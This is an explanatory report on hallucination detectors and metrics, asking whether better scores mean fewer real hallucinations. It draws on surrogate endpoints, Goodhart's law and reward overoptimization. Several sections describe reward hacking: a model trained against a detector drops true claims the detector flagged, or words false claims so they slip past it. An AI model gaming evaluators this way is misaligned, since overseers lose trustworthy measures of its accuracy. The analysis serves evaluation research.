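# Whether better scores on hallucination metrics mean fewer real hallucinations in language models

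## What is measured and what it stands for

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is correct, so readers often cannot spot errors from the wording alone. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. In this report, a hallucination is any statement that a model presents as true but that is either false or unsupported by the source it was told to use. Invented people in a short story are not hallucinations, because the story does not present them as real. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey by Alansari and Luqman, also distinguishes creative invention from hallucination.

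Counting hallucinations by hand is slow. Someone has to read each answer, pick out its assertions and look up every one. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about four dollars for each short biography they checked this way. Most researchers therefore use a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the true hallucination rate. Claims that a new method reduces hallucinations usually rest on an improvement in that score. To tell whether hallucinations have also decreased, we need to examine what the score counts.

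### Ten claims about a fossil collector

Suppose a user pastes in a museum leaflet about Mary Anning and types "Tell me a bio of Mary Anning", the wording Min and colleagues used. The leaflet leaves some things out and misprints the year of her death. The model's reply contains ten separate claims.

| Claim in the answer | True? | In the leaflet? |
|---|---|---|
| Anning was English | yes | yes |
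| She collected fossils | yes | yes |
| She was born in Lyme Regis | yes | yes |
| She was born in 1799 | yes | yes |
| Her father was a cabinetmaker | yes | yes |
| She found a plesiosaur skeleton in 1823 | yes | yes |
| She found a pterosaur in 1828 | yes | no |
| She died of breast cancer | yes | no |
| She studied at the University of Oxford | no | no |
| She died in 1851 | no (1847) | yes, by misprint |

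Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, and two claims lack it, those about Oxford and the year of death. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, and three claims lack it, those about the pterosaur, the cause of death and Oxford. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two properties as independent, so an unfaithful statement can be true and a faithful one can be false.

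The number of hallucinations in the answer therefore depends on what one checks it against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every evaluation should state what that is. The evaluator first chooses a reference world, which may be the real world, a document or a database, and a conflict policy, a rule for which source to follow when two disagree. If the leaflet overrides every other source, 1851 is correct. The evaluator then labels each claim true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false under the chosen world and policy.

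This last step sets the unit of counting, which can change the result. If the model corrects the year of death but leaves the Oxford claim unchanged, the number of false claims halves, while the number of answers containing a hallucination stays the same. The example gives one reason to ask, as Liu and colleagues do, what a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" would be measuring.

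*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, and treats factuality as a separate problem. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is wrong, but under this definition it is not a hallucination. Similarly, if most of the pages in the training data gave 1851 for Anning's death, the claim would be a factual error but not a hallucination. The distinction helps in finding the cause of an error, since better training data would fix this one and making the model more willing to admit ignorance would not. It makes no difference to someone reading the biography, and this report uses the broader definition. Readers of benchmark results still need to know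 which definition applies, because the choice directly shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

From here on the leaflet matters only where a detector needs a source text, and the two hallucinations are Oxford and 1851.

### How detectors score the answer

A detector is any automatic procedure that labels or scores a claim or answer as hallucinated. Types of detectors differ mainly in what they compare the answer with.

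The oldest approach counts the words an output shares with a reference text that someone has written or chosen. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ROUGE, which works this way, among the simple measures of overlap. Such a measure can score a false sentence above a true one. If the reference is "She died in 1847", the false output "She died in 1851" shares three of its four words with the reference, while the correct paraphrase "Her death came in 1847" shares only two of its five.

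Entailment classifiers deal with meaning. They take two sentences and output the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) applies such a classifier to summaries. It pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averages these. In the paper's worked example, three summary sentences get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for a score of 0.67, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 0.985. With the leaflet as source, the Anning answer would lose marks for the pterosaur, which is real, but none for 1851. This is acceptable in a measure of faithfulness, but it is a defect if the score is read as a measure of truth.

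Claim-by-claim checkers split an answer into short claims, retrieve documents for each one, and have a language model decide whether the documents support it. FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search and adds one step that rewrites vague references such as "she" and another that discards irrelevant claims. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that one could in principle verify, leaving out opinions and advice, and uses each claim as a search query. It is still used with newer models, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). A search for Anning's death would return 1847, and the checker would mark 1851 as unsupported. But VeriScore uses "unsupported" both for claims that the search results contradict and for claims on which they are inconclusive, so a true claim about her father's trade would also be marked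 unsupported if none of the ten or fewer results mentioned it.

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) gives the judge a source document and a summary and asks whether they are consistent, yes or no. A judge can also grade the Anning answer without a document, but then it relies only on its training and may well share the misconception it should catch.

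Other detectors use no outside evidence and measure how much the model's answers vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) has the model write 20 more passages on the same person. One variant then prompts a language model to say whether each passage supports the sentence being checked. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 of 20 new biographies put Anning at Oxford, that claim scores 0.75. But a true detail, such as the father's trade, may score high simply because most of the new passages leave it out.

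Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, check each claim by turning it into questions. One question might be "When did Mary Anning die?", which the model answers three times. The method groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread. If two of the four give 1851, one gives 1847 and one gives 1849, the entropy is 1.5 bits, a sign that the claim may be wrong. If all four give 1851, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error, since Anning died in 1847. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and does not cover falsehoods the model has learned firmly.

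Finally, probes use a model's internal activations rather than its text. Activations are the long list of numbers that the model's layers compute for each word-piece as it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, using examples that someone has already labelled true or false. Farquhar and colleagues use one for comparison, a logistic regression that takes the model's final hidden state and outputs the probability that its answer is correct. At the word "1851", such a probe would output a probability without using any record of Anning's life. It relies on the labelled examples and on new questions being similar to them.

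### Scoring the detector

Most of these methods produce a number for each claim, so a researcher who wants a yes or no has to choose a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector gives the Oxford claim 0.90, the cabinetmaker claim 0.60, the cause of death 0.45, the year of death 0.40, and the remaining six claims, all true, between 0.02 and 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the Oxford and cabinetmaker claims.

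Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that a detector flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags, here one of eight, or 12.5%. With the threshold lowered to 0.38, the detector also flags the year of death, which is a hallucination, and the cause of death, which is correct. Sensitivity rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to 25%.

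AUROC measures the detector without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Two false claims and eight true ones make 16 false-true pairs. The Oxford claim scores higher than all eight true claims and the year of death scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

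Unlike those three figures, which describe the detector, factual precision describes the answer. It is the share of the answer's claims that the checker finds supported. Min and colleagues compute this share for each answer and average it over the prompts to which the model responds. A checker without errors would give the Anning answer 8/10. Each claim has equal weight, so the score depends on how the text is split into claims. If the split also produced two trivial claims, that Anning was a person and that Lyme Regis is a place, the same text would score 10/12. Factual precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, imagine a model that would achieve excellent factual precision by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

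VeriScore penalizes very short answers by combining precision with a form of recall. If S of an answer's |C| claims are supported, precision is P = S/|C| and recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims that the tested models produce on that kind of task. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If K is 16, the Anning answer has P = 0.8, R = 0.5 and a score of about 0.62.

Metrics differ even more in how they treat abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. If a model writes two biographies, one with a factual precision of 80% and one with 40%, its average is 60%. If it declines to write the weaker one, FActScore leaves that prompt out and the average becomes 80%, whereas VeriScore would enter a zero for it. Neither rule is right in every case. Bang and colleagues include both questions about things that do not exist, which a model ought to decline,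 and questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they expect an ideal model to answer.

### The chain of substitution

What matters in the end is the errors that users meet when they put a model to their own purposes. Nobody can observe all of these, so evaluators collect test prompts and study the errors there. Finding those errors takes human judgement, so annotators label the answers. Annotators are expensive, so a detector takes over from them. Each step puts something easier to measure in place of something harder:

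errors met by users → errors on test prompts → human labels of those errors → detector scores

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The biographies that Min and colleagues had annotated cover 183 people, all of whom have Wikipedia pages. This makes the answers easy to check, but they are weak evidence of how a model handles questions about tax or medication. Bang and colleagues therefore ask that a benchmark represent real uses, and warn against optimizing narrowly for the benchmark.

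Labels can also be wrong. The FActScore annotators judged each claim against English Wikipedia, by design, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts as an error. When two annotators of the SelfCheckGPT passages disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the harsher label, which is defensible but raises the error count. Scores can then differ from the labels, as the invented detector's did above for the cabinetmaker and for 1851.

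A detector can also stand in for another detector, which itself stands in for human judgment. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, *VeriFastScore*, to reproduce VeriScore's output in a fraction of the time, and assessed it mainly by its agreement with VeriScore.

### Three levels of agreement

"Agrees with human judgement" can mean two things when said of a proxy. Item-level agreement means that the detector flags the individual claims or answers that are in fact wrong, which is what somebody needs in order to hide or mark doubtful sentences. Model-level agreement means that the proxy gives each model about the right hallucination rate, or at least puts the models in the right order. Rajendhran and colleagues report the two separately, as correlations across responses and across models. A proxy can get a model's overall rate right while misjudging individual claims.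 At the threshold of 0.5, for example, the invented detector misses one of the two false claims and flags a true one. The two mistakes cancel, so it reports a factual precision of 80%, which is exactly right.

Change-level agreement means that when a developer improves the score by changing the training, the prompt or the way the model picks its words, the true hallucination rate falls too. Developers who claim to have reduced hallucinations are claiming that this fall occurred. Neither of the other two kinds of agreement guarantees it, because an intervention may change features of an answer that affect the score but have no bearing on whether the answer is true.

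The Anning answer shows how. Suppose the developer trains the model against the invented detector, and the model learns to leave out the remark about her father, which was true but had been flagged. The detector now flags one of the nine remaining claims, so the reported factual precision rises from 80% to 89%. The true figure falls from 80% to 78%, since seven of the nine are correct, and the biography still contains the false claims that Anning went to Oxford and died in 1851.

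## When a better score implies fewer hallucinations, in theory

In the Anning example, the score improved because the detector made different mistakes, while both false claims remained. Whether this can happen depends on the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and on whether these stay the same when the model changes.

### The measured rate

Let h be the true hallucination rate, here the share of a model's claims that are false, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Correct claims make up 1 − h of the total, so the share of all claims that the detector flags, p, is

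p = s·h + f·(1 − h) = f + (s − f)·h

Epidemiologists use the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models.

The second form of the equation is a straight line with slope s − f. If s and f stay fixed and s exceeds f, then p falls exactly when h falls. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the slope is 0.7, so a ten-point fall in h lowers p by seven points. Even a detector that makes many errors can therefore show whether h fell, as long as s and f don't change. Statisticians call the slope Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often.

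The condition that s and f stay constant is hard to meet. Suppose the true hallucination rate h is 20%, the metric's sensitivity s is 0.8 and its false-positive rate f is 0.1, so the measured rate is 24%. A developer then trains the model, and the measured rate drops to 18.8%. If s and f haven't changed, the true rate has fallen to about 12.6%. But if training has lowered s to 0.5 and left f at 0.1, the true rate has risen to 22%, because 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.78 is also 18.8%. The developer can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

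A detector's overall sensitivity can fall even if the detector doesn't change. For example, if it catches 90% of wrong dates but only 10% of wrong explanations of why something happened, it will catch a smaller share of all errors after a training run that makes the model produce fewer wrong dates and more wrong explanations.

| Kind of claim | Before training | Flagged | After training | Flagged |
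|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | 350 | 315 | 220 | 198 |
| Wrong explanations | 50 | 5 | 220 | 22 |
| Correct claims | 1,600 | 160 | 1,560 | 156 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 480 (24%) | 2,000 | 376 (18.8%) |

The detector treats each kind of claim as it did before, but its overall sensitivity falls from 320 out of 400 to 220 out of 440 because a larger share of the errors is now of the kind it misses.

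A little algebra splits any change in the score into its sources. Writing Δ for a change and h′ for the true rate after training,

Δp = (s − f)·Δh + h′·Δs + (1 − h′)·Δf

In the table, the three terms are +1.4, −6.6 and 0 points, which add up to the reported fall of 5.2. The last term caused the problem in the Anning biography, where leaving out the father's trade cut f from one in eight to zero while s stayed at one half.

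That last term deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because most claims are correct and so 1 − h′ is large. With h constant at 20%, sensitivity would have to drop by 26 points to improve the score by 5.2 points, but the false-positive rate would have to drop by only 6.5 points. A model that learns to phrase true statements in a way the checker recognizes can therefore show a sizeable drop in measured hallucinations without making fewer false claims.

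The imbalance grows as models get better. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when one item of online content in a thousand breaks a platform's rules, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand already makes about half of the detections false. For the detector above, halving the true hallucination rate from 2% to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 11.4% to 10.7%, and so would a fall in the false-positive rate f from 10% to about 9.3%. Poor sensitivity causes the opposite problem, missed failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model monitoring transaction agents detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and gave a failure rate of zero on one dataset, from which the true rate cannot be calculated.

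A detector's error rates can differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judge scores put it 11.5 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 21.8 points behind. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was similar for the two models (0.64 and 0.67), yet the raw scores still showed a gap of 3.8 points where the true gap was 0.3. The test compared two separate models, not one model before and after training, but training also produces a different model from the one on which the detector was validated. Human labels can correct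 the bias, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, but only if they reflect the detector's errors on the model under test.

### Why correlations do not chain

A more common argument leaves out error rates and is invalid, though it sounds reasonable. According to this argument, a new method makes the model more truthful because it improves a score that correlates with human judgements of truth.

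In an invented example, a developer has trained five of ten models to attach citations. The score gives one point for citations and one point for a low hallucination rate. Two of the five models with citations have a low rate, as do three of the five without. Citations and a low hallucination rate each correlate at 0.63 with the score because each contributes one of its two points, but they correlate at −0.2 with each other.

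The general limits follow from splitting each quantity into a part that moves with the score and a remainder that doesn't. Let a be the correlation between the intervention and the score, and b the correlation between the score and the truth. The correlation between the intervention and the truth is then

a·b + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)·c

where c is the correlation between the two remainders, namely whatever the intervention does that the score fails to register, and whatever part of truthfulness the score fails to register. Nothing in a or b restricts c, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that both extremes can occur. If an intervention correlates 0.5 with the proxy and the proxy correlates 0.7 with the truth, the intervention's correlation with the truth can therefore be anything from about −0.27 to 0.97.

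For positive a and b, the sign is certain only when a² + b² exceeds 1. If a proxy correlates 0.7 with the truth, an intervention must therefore correlate more than 0.71 with the proxy for the sign to be certain. According to the same post, if nothing else links the three quantities, the expected correlation is the product ab, here 0.35. That estimate is reasonable for an intervention chosen without regard to the detector's weaknesses, but less reliable for a model trained against the detector, because such training favours whatever raises the score, including changes that make the answers less true.

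Even the wide interval is valid only if all three correlations come from the same set of models or answers. In practice, b often comes from an older validation study on older models, and then the bounds do not apply.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths is slow and expensive, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or blood pressure, and hope that a treatment that improves it also helps the patient.

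The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involves heart rhythm. A heart attack can leave a patient with extra beats in the ventricles, which can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. It was therefore natural to expect that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), begun in 1987, tested this idea. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of ten months, because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and the risk of death from arrhythmia was 3.6 times as high. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra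 beats, and that a second trial, of another drug, also stopped early because more patients were dying.

The heart monitors in CAST were accurate. The beats they counted did become rarer, and the harm had a different cause. The table of dates and explanations shows the same pattern, since the wrong dates that the detector was good at finding also became rarer.

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test for a surrogate in 1989. In his definition, which *Informed decision-making* quotes, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help predict the outcome. For a hallucination detector to meet this criterion, a claim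 with a given score would have to be equally likely to be false whether the old model or the new one wrote it.

The detector in the table fails Prentice's criterion. Before training, 80 of the 1,520 claims it left unflagged were false, or 5.3%. After training, 220 of 1,624 were, or 13.5%. But the detector would also fail if training halved the true rate to 10% and left s and f unchanged. The measured rate would correctly fall, to 17%, but the share of unflagged claims that are false would change from 5.3% to 2.4%, so knowing which model wrote a claim would still add information. The criterion is therefore stricter than a developer needs if they only want to know whether hallucinations went up or down.

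Statisticians in medicine have reached a similar conclusion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement probably unrealistic, and Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that it may have made researchers too pessimistic about surrogates in general. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that the requirement is also hard to check because a single trial usually has too little statistical power.

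Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues therefore pooled many trials and separated two kinds of association. Individual-level association means that patients with a better surrogate value tend to have a better outcome, given the treatment they received. Trial-level association means that the treatment improved the outcome more in trials where it improved the surrogate more. Extra heartbeats could be a good warning sign in an individual patient and still be a poor guide to which drug to prescribe. Individual-level association corresponds to item-level agreement between a detector and the truth, and trial-level association corresponds to change-level agreement.

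To validate a hallucination score in this way, researchers would collect a range of interventions, such as new prompts, training methods and decoding methods. For each one, they would record the change in the score and the change in the hallucination rate that human checkers find, then fit a line through the points. The scatter around the line would show how large an improvement in the score has to be before it predicts any real fall in hallucinations. Each intervention supplies only one point, however many answers the detector has graded, so a validation set of 10,000 labelled claims from one model provides almost no evidence about trial-level association.

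The analogy with CAST is weak in several places. Developers train language models against detectors, so a model may learn to word the same false date in a way that the detector misses. The drugs in CAST did not train the heart against the monitor. Death is also a far clearer outcome than hallucination, because what counts as a hallucination depends on the reference source and the annotator. However, a developer can give the old and new models the same prompts and have people check a sample of the answers within days, so there is less excuse for relying on a surrogate alone.

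People can also overgeneralize from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending its result to heart conditions that the trial never covered. Similarly, one documented failure of a hallucination score doesn't discredit the score for every model and method.

### Selecting and training on the score

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong, and it combines several distinct mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

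Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Any selection on an imperfect measure selects partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Suppose a developer saves twenty versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the best score, which is six points better than average. If true quality and measurement error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by

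Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, the expected gain is three points. The developer has overstated the improvement but has still improved the model.

The other three mechanisms can cause larger problems. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the model into a region where the old relationship between score and truth no longer holds. For example, a judge may find most errors in one-page answers but miss more of them once the model writes twenty pages. Causal Goodhart arises when the score and the truth share a cause. Models may give exact dates mainly on subjects they know well, so a detector may treat exact dates as a sign of truth, but training a model to add dates does not give it the knowledge. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a vendor who tunes a product to a public leaderboard.

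The harm from selecting answers by a detector's score depends on how the detector's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If very large errors are common enough that the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and find the same pattern when both tails are thin. These results concern unlimited tails, so they do not apply literally to factual precision, which cannot exceed 100%. Selection can still fail in practice, because answers with errors the detector misses can get the same perfect score as true answers.

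Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a proxy for human preference. They used models of the GPT-3 generation and studied preference in general, not truthfulness. Because human labels were expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

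The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the model is back where it began, with a much better proxy score to show for it. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, held up longer. Regressional Goodhart alone would never have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal kind.

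This rise and fall is common but not universal. It depends on where the scorer's errors lie in relation to the answers that optimization favours. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes a small example with five possible answers and a starting quality of 0.31. When the scorer overrates answers that are rare at first, best-of-n raises true quality to 0.68 before lowering it toward 0.10. When the scorer overrates the most common answer, quality falls from the start. A scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's score does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

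Recent work on correlated proxies turns this into a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a proxy that has correlation r with the true reward on the outputs of the original model. Following earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, they speak of reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Let g be the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, and D the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when outputs that used to be rare become common. As long as the new model produces only outputs that the old one could have produced, they prove that

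true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(D − g²)

The right-hand side is positive when D is less than g²/(1 − r²). With r = 0.7 and a gain g of one standard deviation, the limit is about 1.96. Training that raises one type of answer from 1% of the output to 21% gives a D of about 4. The true reward is then no longer guaranteed to rise, and could have fallen by half a standard deviation.

This is the correlation bound again. The ratio g/√D is the correlation, over the old model's answers, between an answer's score and how much more likely training made it. The guarantee holds when the square of that ratio plus r² exceeds 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 and r is 0.7, the same values that left the sign open before. To get the guarantee, a developer needs a detector whose scores correlate strongly with the truth, or a training method that raises the score without changing the model much.

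### When an imperfect detector is good enough

A lost guarantee is not a loss, however, and in practice optimizing an imperfect proxy often helps. There is theory behind this too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader with constant error rates marks each one right or wrong. If h is now the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over training time according to

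dh/dt = −η·(J/σ)·h²·(1 − h)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and J is the same s − f that gives the measured-rate line its slope. Everything else on the right is positive while h lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the outcome. With J above zero, wrong answers die out, and a noisy grader only makes this slower. With J below zero they take over. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards.

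Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used programming tasks, where running the code shows whether it works. They trained the model on groups of attempts at the same problem and inverted the test results for a random share of the groups. The model ended within one percentage point of a model trained on clean results when up to 20% of groups were inverted, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. Their explanation is that inverting a whole group reverses its push on the model, so at 20% the average push is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60% of its normal size, and still in the right direction.

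Random inversions are a relatively harmless type of error, because they cancel out over many groups and a model cannot learn to exploit them. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge model that predicted whether the code would pass, the outcome depended on the judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.87, compared with 0.90 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, still above its starting score of 0.49, while the judge's scores kept rising. These were single runs, but they give some support to both sides of the argument, because the weak judge did help, yet someone who watched only its scores would have kept training past the best point.

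Hallucination detectors tend to make systematic errors, as the judges do, rather than random ones like the inversions. For instance, a consistency check passes a falsehood every time if the model has learned it firmly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can drift toward whichever is easier to produce when an evaluator gives sound and fabricated work the same score.

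So the reassuring result holds only if J is positive for each kind of error the model could drift into, not just on average. In the table, J was 0.7 overall before training but zero for wrong explanations, because the detector flagged them at 10%, the same rate as correct claims. A reward based on the detector would not train the model to avoid them. A developer who has validated the detector only on the old model's answers knows only J's average over the errors the old model made.

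## Comparisons with human labels, answer by answer

Researchers estimate a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate by having people label some answers and comparing the detector's label for each answer with the human one. Published results range from near-perfect agreement to chance, depending on the detector, the kind of answer and how researchers score agreement.

### A metric that flags everything

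Kulkarni and colleagues compared six types of metric:

- word overlap, such as ROUGE
- similarity of meaning, such as K-BertScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the answer and the source
- UniEval, a trained evaluator that scores consistency
- Q², which turns the answer into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers
- two yes-or-no classifiers: Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue, and a judge model that the paper calls GPT-4, although its appendix names the smaller GPT-4o mini
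- an ensemble that combines five of these scores

The study covers four datasets and 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The models answered the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and continued the conversations in FaithDial, where each reply should rest on a supplied text. These responses had no human labels, so Kulkarni and colleagues could use them only to test whether the metrics agreed with one another, and the metrics mostly did not. For the comparison with human judgement, the researchers used Begin and HaluEval, which come with answers and labels. Begin contains dialogue replies from four older models, including GPT-2 and T5. HaluEval mixes correct answers with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT wrote.

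| Dataset | Critic (weighted F1) | Judge (weighted F1) | UniEval (PR-AUC) | K-BertScore (PR-AUC) | Q² (PR-AUC) | Ensemble (PR-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
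| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Critic scores 0.83 on the Wizard of Wikipedia replies but 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogue, although both consist of conversations. Half of the HaluEval replies are hallucinated, but Critic flagged 87% of all the replies.

Weighted F1 can also make a useless detector look good. It averages the F1 scores of the hallucinated and faithful classes in proportion to their size. Each class's F1 uses the same formula as VeriScore, 2PR/(P + R), but P is the share of items the detector assigns to the class that belong there, and R is the share of the class that it finds. In Begin's CMU subset, about 83% of the 2,950 replies are hallucinated, and UniEval flagged all but one reply. For the hallucinated class, that gives P = 0.83, R = 1 and an F1 of 0.91. For the faithful class, F1 is practically zero. The weighted average is 0.83 × 0.91, or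 about 0.75, close to Critic's 0.77.

UniEval flagged 3,589 of the 3,601 Wizard of Wikipedia replies. Only about 61% of the replies are hallucinated, so its weighted F1 was just 0.47. On both subsets, its sensitivity and false-positive rate were close to 100%, so J was close to zero.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the metric's limited understanding of hallucination, but the threshold probably contributed. UniEval outputs a continuous score, which they converted to yes or no at the threshold that gave the highest weighted F1. When a score barely separates hallucinated answers from the rest and most answers are hallucinated, that threshold flags everything. The ensemble also flagged all but one of the CMU replies, even though it includes the judge, which reached 0.84 on its own.

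The F1 and PR-AUC columns are not comparable. F1 measures decisions at one threshold, while PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, measures how well a score ranks the items across all thresholds. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the ensemble leads Critic by 2 points in weighted F1 (0.85 to 0.83), which the paper's appendix gives for all the metrics. Comparing the ensemble's PR-AUC of 0.96 with Critic's F1 of 0.83 makes the lead look like 13 points. The two measures also have different chance levels. A random score has a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive items, which varies by dataset.

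The judge did best on average, with a weighted F1 of 0.74, but its verdicts depend on how the researchers coded its options. They counted any reply that goes beyond the source as hallucinated, which makes sense when measuring faithfulness. They used the same coding for TruthfulQA, so a correct answer that adds consistent detail also counts as a hallucination there.

Yes-or-no labels don't show whether a metric can recognize partial support, which is another weakness of the older metrics. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of them with human ratings of 12,681 statements and the sources they cite. The best metric's scores correlated at 0.604 with the ratings. The leading metrics could tell full support from none, but did poorly on citations that support only part of a statement.

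### Word overlap and the length of an answer

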